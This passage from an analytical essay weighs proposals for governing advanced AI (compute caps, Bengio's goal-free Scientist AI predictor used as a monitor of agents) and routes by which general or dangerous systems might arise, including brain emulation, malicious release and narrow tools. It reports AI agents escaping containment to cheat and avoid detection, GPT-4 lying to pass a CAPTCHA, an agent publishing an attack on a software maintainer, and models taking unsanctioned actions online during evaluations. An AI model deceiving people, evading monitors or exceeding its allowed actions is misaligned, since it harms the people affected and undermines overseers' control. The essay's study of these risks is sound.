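Limits on computation would provide a backstop, mainly against superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Aguirre proposes initially capping the total computation behind any model's output at 10²⁷ operations, more than anyone had used to train a model when he wrote in March 2025. A second cap, of 10²⁰ operations per second, would limit how fast a model can run. By his rough conversion, that is the output of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

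Governments could enforce these caps through the chips themselves, since only a few companies make the most advanced ones. A chip could be designed to connect only to others on an approved list, or to stop working unless it regularly received a new licence. Timing its reply to a signed message could also help to prove its location. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,500 kilometres away.

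The caps would weaken as methods improved. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable systems, after five years a developer could do with 10²⁷ operations what would have taken nearly 10²⁹ at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the caps, which would then apply to a growing range of ordinary hardware.

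The exemption for passive systems may be an even bigger weakness. A company could release a very capable model that only answers questions, and a customer could then add the software that turns it into an agent. Aguirre concedes that raising any one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to plan poorly or to avoid questions about what to do. If Carlsmith's arguments hold, either approach would probably make a model less useful, so its makers would need a legal reason to take it.

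The plan deals better with competition between firms than with competition between states. A law that covers everyone selling in a country protects careful companies there from reckless rivals. Liability alone might not deter a company that hopes to win a large share of annual world output, which Aguirre puts at $100 trillion, particularly if a disaster would bankrupt the company anyway. The plan's licences, court orders and personal penalties help where liability falls short.

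None of these proposals would bind a foreign government. Aguirre thinks the United States and China would each have to decide that superintelligence is against their own interests, and then sign an agreement that both could verify. He argues that they should, because a system nobody can control would take power away from whichever country built it. He notes that armies have not created cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, although they probably could. Carlsmith adds that fewer countries have nuclear weapons today than one might have predicted in 1950. But a country gains little from going halfway towards an army of clones, whereas each improvement in AI is immediately useful to companies and armed forces, so a government that wanted to stop would find it hard to say where. Aguirre admits that major powers have rarely let others prevent them from developing a technology they strongly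 wanted.

None of the main AI laws in force in the European Union or the United States sets a limit like this. Aguirre points out that the EU's AI Act does not treat AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk or prevent their development, and that it exempts military AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that similar laws in New York and Illinois would take effect at the start of 2027. A developer can comply with all of these laws and still build a system with all three properties.

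### Bengio's predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report, wants to remove goals from the model itself. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Bengio, 2026) describes how agents have recently escaped containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it.

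The proposal for Scientist AI is based on the claim that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals, meaning a preference for some outcomes over others. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, have far fewer opportunities to act, and have no goals. It would take a question and a possible answer, and return the probability that the answer is true. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would combine them to estimate the probability. In principle, each question has only one correct probability given the data, so the system would have no freedom to choose an answer for its effect on the user.

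Ordinary language models learn from what people write, which includes lies, flattery and attempts to get their own way. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes labelling the training data differently. If an article claims that a drug is safe, the system would record that the article said so and estimate separately whether the drug is safe. Training would also never reward a prediction for what happened after somebody used it. A chatbot trained on users' approval can learn to tell people what they want to hear, but this predictor would receive no such signal.

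The predictor could also check the actions of agents. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch, and the predictor assesses the proposal before the patch is installed. The 2026 design compares the odds of harm with and without the action. Suppose the chance of a serious failure is 1% with the patch and 0.1% without it. The odds are about ten times higher with the patch, a difference of 2.3 on the logarithmic scale that Bengio and colleagues use. If the operator had set the limit at 1, the system would block the patch.

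The 2026 paper also proves, under stated assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To help cause a disaster, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger on many related questions in a coordinated way. If this required 50 particular errors, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of all 50 would be 1 in 10⁵⁰. Real errors are not independent, so the argument depends on training not tending to push them in the same direction. Bengio and colleagues try to ensure this by preventing the consequences of predictions from affecting training.

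This argument is more precise than Karnofsky's, but it still has large gaps. Nobody has yet published a complete method for labelling the data as the design requires. The result also does not cover honest mistakes, or dangers for which the data contain no evidence. In the short term, the 2025 plan is to build the safety check by fine-tuning an existing leading model. That model would already have learned to imitate people, so the argument about training without goals would not apply to it.

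The 2025 proposal describes how people could also turn the predictor into an agent. They would repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach a goal, have other software carry out the answer, and feed the results back in. This would undo Karnofsky's separation, since anyone who can read a displayed plan can also execute it. Bengio and colleagues would use a second copy of the system to block dangerous questions and answers, but they say that technical measures can't solve the problem without laws and treaties. Somebody with their own copy of the model could remove the check.

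Competition is a serious obstacle to replacing agents with Scientist AI. According to the 2025 proposal, rivalry between companies and between countries favours more autonomous systems. In Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio acknowledges that most leading laboratories are still pursuing agents because they expect immediate profits and lower costs. He hopes countries will agree on limits more easily if they have a safe way to get many of the same benefits. In CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*, he also calls on companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable systems.

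Scientist AI has better prospects as a check on agents. A company using it this way can keep selling agents, and an automatic check avoids much of the delay that Gwern expected from human reviewers. But it could be expensive. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says the checker must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, which would mean training it on the same scale as the leading models. LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build it, started with $30 million according to TRT World, or $40 million according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The money is meant to fund a demonstration of the method that persuades governments, donors or AI companies to pay for the full version.

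In July 2026, LawZero said its current research includes agentic systems built on top of the predictor. Its safety proof does not cover these systems. Companies that adopt them would still be under pressure to work faster, and could respond by checking fewer actions or by raising the level of risk at which the predictor blocks an action.

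## Copying humans as a route to general AI

Companies turn tools into agents because customers want work done and rivals offer to do it, which does not require anyone to want a copy of a person. But on the specialist view, the wish to replicate human beings is one of only two motives that could produce a general system. Whether that is right depends on whether "replicate" means copying the human brain, copying what people write and do, or building a system that does a worker's job.

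### Copying the brain

Brain emulation means running a computer model of a particular brain in enough detail that the model behaves as that brain would. An emulated human would be general from the start, because it would have every ability of the person it came from.

In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described how a computer might emulate a human brain. Technicians would preserve a brain after death, cut it into extremely thin slices and scan them. Software would trace each neuron through the images and work out its connections, and a computer would then run the resulting network. This would require understanding how the brain's parts affect one another, but not how the brain produces thought.

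Robin Hanson built an economic case on this idea in *The Age of Em* (2016). He compared emulation to moving an old program to a new kind of computer. Rewriting the program requires a thorough understanding of it, but a programmer who can imitate the old machine can run the program unchanged. This approach fits his view that intelligence consists of many specific tools, since a copied brain would include all of them. A company could also copy its best engineer a thousand times, and competition among the copies would push their wages down towards the cost of running them. In Hanson's account, the motive for copying people is profit, so nobody has to want a human likeness for its own sake.

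The technology has advanced considerably since 2008, though mostly in small animals. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that the cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from $16,500 in the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, partly because AI now does much of the tracing. The table adds a 2026 fly map to their survey.

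| Animal | Neurons | Wiring that researchers have mapped | What simulations reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | About 300 | All of it, in several individuals | Crawling and simple responses to surroundings |
| Fruit fly | 166,700, including the nerve cord | All of it | Parts of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | The cortex at rest |
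| Human | About 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, with about 16,000 cells, 104 of them fully checked | A network the size of the cortex, without any person's wiring |

The fly is the most advanced case. A wiring diagram records how many synapses, the junctions where signals pass between neurons, each neuron makes with every other. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the diagram of a fly's brain into a working model by about the simplest method possible, which Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes. Every simulated neuron had the same properties. It added up its inputs, slowly lost charge, and fired when the total passed a threshold. The strength of the connection from one neuron to another was:

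strength = k × number of synapses

The sign is negative if the first neuron inhibits others. The researchers found a single value of k for the whole brain by trial and error. If one neuron makes 20 excitatory synapses on a target and another makes 5 inhibitory ones, the target receives a net excitation of 15k when both fire.

When the researchers activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the model accurately predicted which neurons respond to tastes and are needed to start feeding. That is impressive for such a crude model and suggests that much of a fly's behaviour depends on how its neurons are connected. But Mineault points out that flies' brains are very similar to one another and that wiring drives their function, whereas learning shapes much more of what a mammal's cortex does. Success with flies may therefore be weak evidence that human brains can be modelled in the same way.

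The startup Eon Systems, where Shiu works, then connected this model to a simulated body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes the company's video, in which the fly stretches its legs, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. Eon calls this the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours. Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* explains that the original scan covered only the brain, so Eon could not trace the real motor neurons and instead linked brain signals to movement patterns in the body software. The simulated fly also can't form long-term memories, because its connections never change. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* adds that Eon had published the code for the existing brain model but not for the new part, the link to the body. The company plans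 to emulate a mouse within two years.

Two maps published in 2026 added some of the missing anatomy. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* describes one from June that joins the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. The researchers found that local circuits often control an action without a central command from the brain, so a model of the brain alone leaves out much of what controls the fly's actions. A map of a male fly followed in September. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* reports that it contains 124 million connections and required seven electron microscopes running for a year.

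Within days, people were posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault looked for the code behind these demonstrations and found that most did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. A fly that appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber made little use of what it saw and could play only the track it had trained on.

Wiring diagrams also leave out the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. Researchers published the worm's wiring in 1986, but simulations still reproduce only a small part of its behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Randi and colleagues used light to activate worm neurons and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also influence each other through chemicals released outside the synapses.

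Researchers can already simulate much larger networks, but these are not copies of individual brains. The Allen Institute's *one of worlds most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a model of a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The team built it from databases of cell types and connections, so it represents a typical mouse cortex, not a particular mouse's. Another team showed that the JUPITER supercomputer could run a network with the human cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, according to Futurism's *Computer Brain*. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a simulator of similar scale, with 100 trillion synapses. None of these can contain a particular person's memories or skills, because nobody has mapped more than a tiny fraction of any human brain.

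Reconstructing a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 a neuron, and mammals' neurons are harder to trace than those of a young fish. The images would fill at least 2 zettabytes, about 2,000 times as much as images of a mouse brain. Recording a brain's activity is even harder. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded single spikes from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm. They expect that researchers studying mammals will have to infer much of what neurons do from their structure and chemistry.

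Better AI could shorten this work considerably, as it already has for tracing neurons, but then general-purpose AI would be a cause of brain emulation rather than a result. The claim about copying is false as an account of how general systems arise. The leading models were trained on data and contain no scanned brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. Many of them want to understand the brain or test treatments, though some hope for AI with a more human architecture. Emulation could still become a second route to general AI.

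### Copying what people write and do

Language models can more fairly be called copies of people, since they get their skills from predicting human text. Developers also train them to imitate demonstrations, in which a person writes a good answer or completes a task. Drexler noted in 2019 that agents could also learn physical actions by imitating videos from the internet.

Developers can copy humans without wanting to build a human-like mind. They train models on human text because it is the largest available record of people explaining things, solving problems and doing their jobs. A model picks up human habits of expression along with these skills, since both help it predict the next word.

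The copy is also limited. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches a person's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the processes inside the brain. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on one person's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if someone asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent a plausible story. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there wasn't one. The diary does not contain enough information to reconstruct the writer's brain, because many different brains could have produced the same text.

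A model trained on the web is even further from being a copy of anyone. It has to predict a solicitor's letter, a teenager's joke and a physicist's lecture notes, and no single person could write all three well. Its breadth comes from the combined writing of millions of people. A perfect copy of one of them would be much less general than ChatGPT, which weakens the idea that people get general AI by copying a human.

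Leading models also perform differently from people, making mistakes on easy pictures. Reinforcement learning takes them further from imitation because it rewards correct answers even when the method is unlike a person's. AlphaZero is the extreme case, since it had no human games to copy.

It is harder to say whether models also copy human goals. Drexler argued that human-like skills need not bring human-like goals, and that a system could learn an unlimited range of bounded tasks without acquiring anything like a person's long-term ambitions. This seems right for a system that learns to walk by watching videos. It is less reassuring for a model trained on text, because people often write to persuade, flatter or deceive. Yoshua Bengio designed his predictor without goals partly to avoid copying such motives. GPT-4 used a familiar human tactic when it lied to get past a CAPTCHA, though it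 did not need a human ambition to do so.

Some companies do want AI that resembles a human. Drexler's example is XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included forming supportive emotional relationships with users and keeping conversations going as long as possible. But a companion can be convincing without being able to repair a spreadsheet or design a drug, so demand for human-like company is a weak reason to build a general system. That demand was also not needed to make language models broad.

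Developers trained AI systems on an enormous amount of material made by people, and the systems gained wide-ranging abilities. In this case, the claim that general AI comes from replicating humans is true only if "replicating" includes learning from what people have made. The developers didn't need an unusual desire to recreate a human being.

### Copying the job

A developer could also try to build a system that does whatever a worker does, without copying how people think. This calls for more breadth than automating a single task. An office manager at a small firm might book travel, chase an unpaid invoice, calm an angry customer and notice that a contract lacks a signature, all in one morning. Suppose separate tools could handle 18 of the manager's 20 tasks, and each task takes the same amount of time. The tools would save 90% of the manager's time, but the firm would still need somebody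 to do the other two tasks and to recognize which tool each new problem called for. A system that could do the whole job would therefore be worth more to the firm than one would expect from its score on any one task.

The firm might want some human-like abilities for compatibility with its offices and software, which were built for people. For example, an agent that can read a screen and click buttons can use a program that can't be operated any other way. But the firm has no reason to want the manager's memories, moods or need for sleep.

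The leading laboratories began with the goal of building AGI and have been open about it. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, so a system could qualify without resembling the people who do that work. The ambition is much older than these companies. Drexler observes that AI researchers since Alan Turing, who proposed his test of machine intelligence in 1950, have described their aim as matching human capabilities in a broad sense.

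In his 2019 report, Drexler wrote that "scientific curiosity and long-standing aspirations" would encourage people to build AGI agents with open-ended, self-directed, human-like capabilities. He thought the stronger pressures of economic and military competition did not require such agents.

The laboratories' founding aims give this some support. A company that sets out to build AGI before it has a product can't be responding to customer demand. If demand for particular tasks had been the only influence, the leading firms might have started by selling narrow tools and broadened gradually. Specialists can fairly count this in their favour, since aspiration plainly helped start the work.

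Spending since then mostly suggests a profit motive rather than curiosity. Developers now pay for training in the skills that particular industries want, and Bengio thinks the laboratories pursue agents for profit. Curiosity alone would not explain these choices, though it could explain why some founders and researchers chose this business over an easier one. The two motives often lead to the same purchases, so budgets aren't enough to fully separate them.

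The spending is consistent with Drexler's remark, because he was writing about agents with open-ended goals of their own. A company that pays for a coding agent wants it to finish the assigned work, and would be alarmed if it chose a different project. His remark would be wrong if it applied to agents in general, since economic competition clearly favours agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. But the distinction between doing assigned work and pursuing goals of one's own gets harder to maintain as the assignments get longer. An agent that leads a research project has many more choices to make than one that fixes a single error, including which questions to pursue, and Claude already leads some of Anthropic's research.

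If replicating humans means building machines that can do people's jobs, the specialist claim is true of the leading laboratories. But in this sense the claim doesn't identify a special motive, since a farmer who buys a combine harvester to save on wages is also replicating farm workers.

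## Malicious release as a route to general AI

On the specialist view, the other special motive for building a general system is to do harm by deliberately releasing a dangerous one. This involves both building a general system and spreading it, which take very different resources and are usually done by different people.

A hostile group could get a general system in four ways. It could train its own model, assemble an agent from services anyone can buy, steal a developer's model, or download, alter and release an open-weight model. Only training could produce a general model if none already existed.

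### Training a new model

Epoch AI estimates how many arithmetic operations went into training many well-known models. The table adds each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and a rough cost for the chips, assuming that a chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and rents for $2 an hour.

| Model | Weights | Training operations | Rough cost of chip time | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
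| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $29 million | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | $6 million | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | $8 million | 148 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | $92 million | 150 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $690 million | 147 |

Epoch AI marks its operation counts for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative. The cost figures also exclude salaries, data and failed experiments, which can easily exceed the cost of the final run.

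On these assumptions, training Grok 4 would have taken 100,000 chips nearly five months, which no criminal group could plausibly do unnoticed. Training DeepSeek-V3.2 would have taken 1,000 chips about four months. A rich criminal group might be able to afford that, so money is only part of the obstacle. In May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that only highly capable states had the investment, training data and expertise to use AI to its full potential in advanced cyber operations. It expected most other groups to use or repurpose commercial and open-source models.

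A criminal group would also gain little by training its own model, since it could download DeepSeek-V3.2 for free instead of spending millions to match it.

States are the main exception. A government that trained a general model mainly to attack its enemies would fit the specialist claim quite well, but it would probably not release the model.

### Assembling an agent from services

In April 2023 an anonymous user set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it, among other things, to destroy humanity. It ran on Auto-GPT, a free program that let OpenAI's GPT-4 set itself tasks and work through them in a loop. ChaosGPT looked up powerful nuclear weapons on the web, tried to recruit another AI agent and posted threats on Twitter, but did little else. The episode is still evidence that somebody will give an agent a goal like this once it is cheap and easy to do so. But the general model was built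 by OpenAI, not the user, and Auto-GPT's developer had written the program for ordinary tasks.

By early 2026 many people were running agents with OpenClaw, a free program by Peter Steinberger that lets a model use a person's files, messages and web browser. In February one of these agents published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Matplotlib graphics software, after he rejected code it had submitted. Shambaugh could not at first tell who was running it. An individual can therefore release an agent that acts against strangers without necessarily meaning them harm.

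Criminals have made more serious use of the same approach. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published in November, described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", which are scaffolding for finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. They combine these with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers illicitly provide access to a company's model through its API, the connection that other software uses to reach the model.

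The most prominent framework is Artex. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says attackers reportedly used it to compromise the European Commission in October. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that Artex and its rivals began as legitimate tools for testing an organisation's defences. It also reports that the security company Infrawatch has found 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 host computers. Some of these services may still be doing legitimate tests.

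The attackers may contribute very little. Johnson cites Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, who described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked for a way in, without saying how to look for one, and the agent found one within 90 minutes. Lawfare had judged in July that attackers could not simply ask an open-weight model to run a whole campaign. The Argentine case doesn't refute that, because getting in is only part of a campaign. Lawfare also described a single hacker who used two closed commercial models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies.

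### Stealing a model

A thief who copied a leading model's weights would avoid the whole cost of training it. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Getting past the developer's security is the hard part, and the thief would then need expensive hardware to run the model at a useful speed.

There is little public evidence of such thefts. In a well-known leak in March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. Meta had built LLaMA for research, and the leak only changed who could use it.

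The illicit resellers in the NCSC's report sell access to a model, not its weights. A developer that discovers the abuse can close the accounts, but it can't take back copied weights.

Distillation is another way to get some of a model's value without its weights. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models. Even if this allegation is true, Moonshot would have been copying a competitor to sell a product, which is an ordinary commercial motive.

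### Altering an open-weight model

Fine-tuning an open-weight model costs very little compared with training one. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter in use per token. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, so fine-tuning it on 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly one part in 190,000 of its original training. At $2 an hour, the chip time would cost about $30. The real bill would be higher, because a model this large has to be spread across many chips that are not always busy, but it would still be tiny compared with $6 million.

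*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains why release is hard to undo. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards and pass on copies, which AISI calls "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Attackers may not need to alter the model, since AISI's testers met few refusals from the open models they tried, and those refusals did not last.

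Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones. The usual measure of the gap is how long ago the best closed models performed as well as today's best open one.

| Source | What it compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |
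| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

The October figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. These results don't show a steady trend, and they depend on the test used. *How far behind are open models* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

A model only a few months behind the leaders can also be much weaker on the hardest tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, found Moonshot's Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the most recent leading models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that in 41 tests on part of the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest comparison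 models succeeded in 20 on average. Moonshot has since published Kimi K3's weights.

Commercial interest, not malice, explains releases like this one. AISI notes that open-weight models let customers keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work and pay only for computing. Companies that want those customers have a good reason to publish their weights, and attackers can then download the same files.

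### Drexler's warning and the wish to seize power

Drexler acknowledged that the service he imagined for developing new AI systems could also build AGI agents whose goals conflict with people's. He thought that advanced services could give more power to people who already use technology to do harm, and he saw no clear line between a safe service and an unsafe agent. He considered it particularly difficult to deal with people who deliberately build adaptable agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

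According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Drexler assumed that someone would eventually build a general agent, "if only for the lulz", but worried more about people misusing AI services.

Wei Dai, in his exchange with Shah, doubted Drexler's expectation that defenders would have strong services before a general agent appeared. Dai argued that if building such an agent quickly would let somebody take over the world before the defences were ready, that alone was a compelling motive to build it. Shah thought Drexler would answer that an agent only slightly more capable than the existing services could not take over the world. Dai then asked why, in that case, Drexler had written at length about special defences against AGI. Shah agreed that the timing was an important point of disagreement and that Drexler's arguments would not convince everyone.

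Dai's objection is the best argument that a hostile motive could create a general system. It applies even if nobody would pay for a general agent, because the builder wants power rather than customers. But it is a poor argument for malicious *release*, since someone who hoped to rule with such a system would not want rivals to have a copy. Large companies and governments are best able to build one first, and they also have ordinary reasons to do so, so an outsider would find it hard to tell which motive was decisive.

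The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones gives a rough idea of how long a head start might be. AISI describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare while only closed models have the newest abilities. A few months is not long to repair a whole country's computer systems. Martin also reports that David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature.

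### Origin and exposure

The attackers that the NCSC and CrowdStrike describe used models that companies had trained and sold or published for ordinary reasons. Hostile use affects who is exposed to a general system and how badly, but does little to explain why the system exists.

ChaosGPT's breadth comes from the model underneath, so it would exist even without a malicious person. A specialist could reply that the agent matters more, and that nobody would have built ChaosGPT without a destructive goal in mind, even as a joke. That is a fair point about agents, because a malicious person can add autonomy and a harmful goal that no company would sell.

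Exposure matters a great deal even if malice rarely creates general systems. Suppose that each organisation with a certain model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of using it to cause a disaster, independently of the others. With n such organisations, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

This is about 0.5% for five organisations and 63% for a thousand. Publishing a model's weights raises this probability by giving more organisations access to the model, whatever the publisher intended.

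A system can also reach the public without a malicious person releasing it. In August 2026 the NCSC responded to incidents in which leading models took unsanctioned actions on the open internet during evaluations. The models' developers had not built them to do harm or chosen to release them in that way.

The most direct evidence that malice creates general systems would be proof that a criminal or terrorist group had trained a broad model of its own. A sharp fall in training costs would make this more likely, and costs are already falling. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20 points higher than the original GPT-4 with about a fifth of the computation. Aguirre cites image recognition, where the computation needed for a given ability has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate holds for general models, one that takes $6 million of chip time to train today would take about $60,000 in five years.

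Even if training were cheap, a hostile group would have little reason to train its own model while it could download a better one for free. It would have a much stronger reason if companies stopped publishing their weights and guarded their APIs well. Aguirre's plan could have a similar effect. If governments stopped companies from building systems that combine breadth, skill and autonomy, anyone who still built one would be breaking the law, and malicious builders would probably account for a much larger share of the new systems.

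## Harms that need only a narrow tool

A person may not need a general system to do damage, whether deliberately or by mistake. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a system with strong abilities in one dangerous field, such as biology, could cause a disaster even if it were mediocre at everything else. Avoiding general systems won't prevent any harm that a narrow tool can do by itself.

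Some of the best-documented cases involve ordinary programs that followed fixed rules and learned nothing, so they weren't AI in the strict sense. But a narrow AI tool doing the same job could fail in the same way, and these cases show how little ability a system needs to cause harm.

### Speed beyond human reaction

On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official description of the selling program, which was designed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

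This rule worked badly in a falling market. If 30,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell about 2,700 in the next. If fast traders passed those contracts back and forth among themselves, the volume might double without any new investor wanting to buy, and the program would try to sell 5,400. CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that the program sent more orders in response to rising volume.

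The futures fell 5.1% in 13 minutes, until the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Their price then steadied, and they recovered their losses within 23 minutes. Meanwhile, the fall had spread to shares, partly because some traders were buying the cheap futures and selling the matching shares. The Dow Jones index dropped by nearly 1,000 points, which briefly erased $1 trillion in market value. Some individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

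Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, did not cause the 2010 Flash Crash but made it worse by trading ahead of slower investors. No program had to be faulty for the crash to happen, because unrelated programs were reacting to one another. Testing each program separately would probably not have revealed the danger.

A single firm can also do a lot of damage quickly. In late July 2012 the US broker Knight Capital installed new code incorrectly. When the market opened on 1 August, this set off a defective function that the firm had left in its order-routing software. According to the US markets regulator, the SEC (2013), the software sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened,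 an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that pointed to an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight also had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving the software with those entering it.

### A wrong rule applied to everyone

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, now called Robodebt, to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. Payments depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

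Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. The scheme would assume the student had earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits and demand repayment, and the student would have to find old payslips to prove it wrong.

A Federal Court judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The software made the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times, whereas a caseworker who misunderstood the rules might have harmed dozens of people before a colleague noticed.

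Machine learning can make this kind of error harder to spot. If a bank trains a loan-scoring model to predict which applicants its staff approved in the past, instead of which borrowers repaid, the model will learn any prejudice in the staff's decisions. Neither error requires a general-purpose system. A system trained on information about seasonal work might even have flagged Robodebt's assumption, although the government would still have had to act on the warning.

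### Dangerous design ability in one field

While preparing a talk for an arms control conference, the drug company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals tested how easily someone could misuse its software. The software normally avoided toxic molecules. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes how the company made it look for them instead. Within hours, the software had generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including a known nerve agent.

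The company made none of the new molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer drug design, points out that the exercise showed how easily someone could redirect the software but did not establish that the molecules were toxic. An attacker would also have to produce the substance, which is a separate and dangerous job. But the tool needed no knowledge outside chemistry and no goal of its own, because a person supplied the goal.

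Biological design has since moved from single molecules to whole viruses. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute designed complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They used Evo 1 and Evo 2, models trained on genetic sequences, and sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. The researchers released their results in September 2025, and *Science* published them in August 2026. Pappas writes in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that these viruses are more than 90% similar to existing ones and threaten only the bacterium *E. coli*.

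Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* reports that the model then did poorly when researchers tested it on proteins from human viruses. This is some evidence that filtering the data works, but the precaution was voluntary. Pappas notes that the model behind the new viruses is open source and that others have already fine-tuned it for different tasks. Allison Berke of the research organisation RAND told Pappas that nobody has a good sense of how quickly such abilities will improve.

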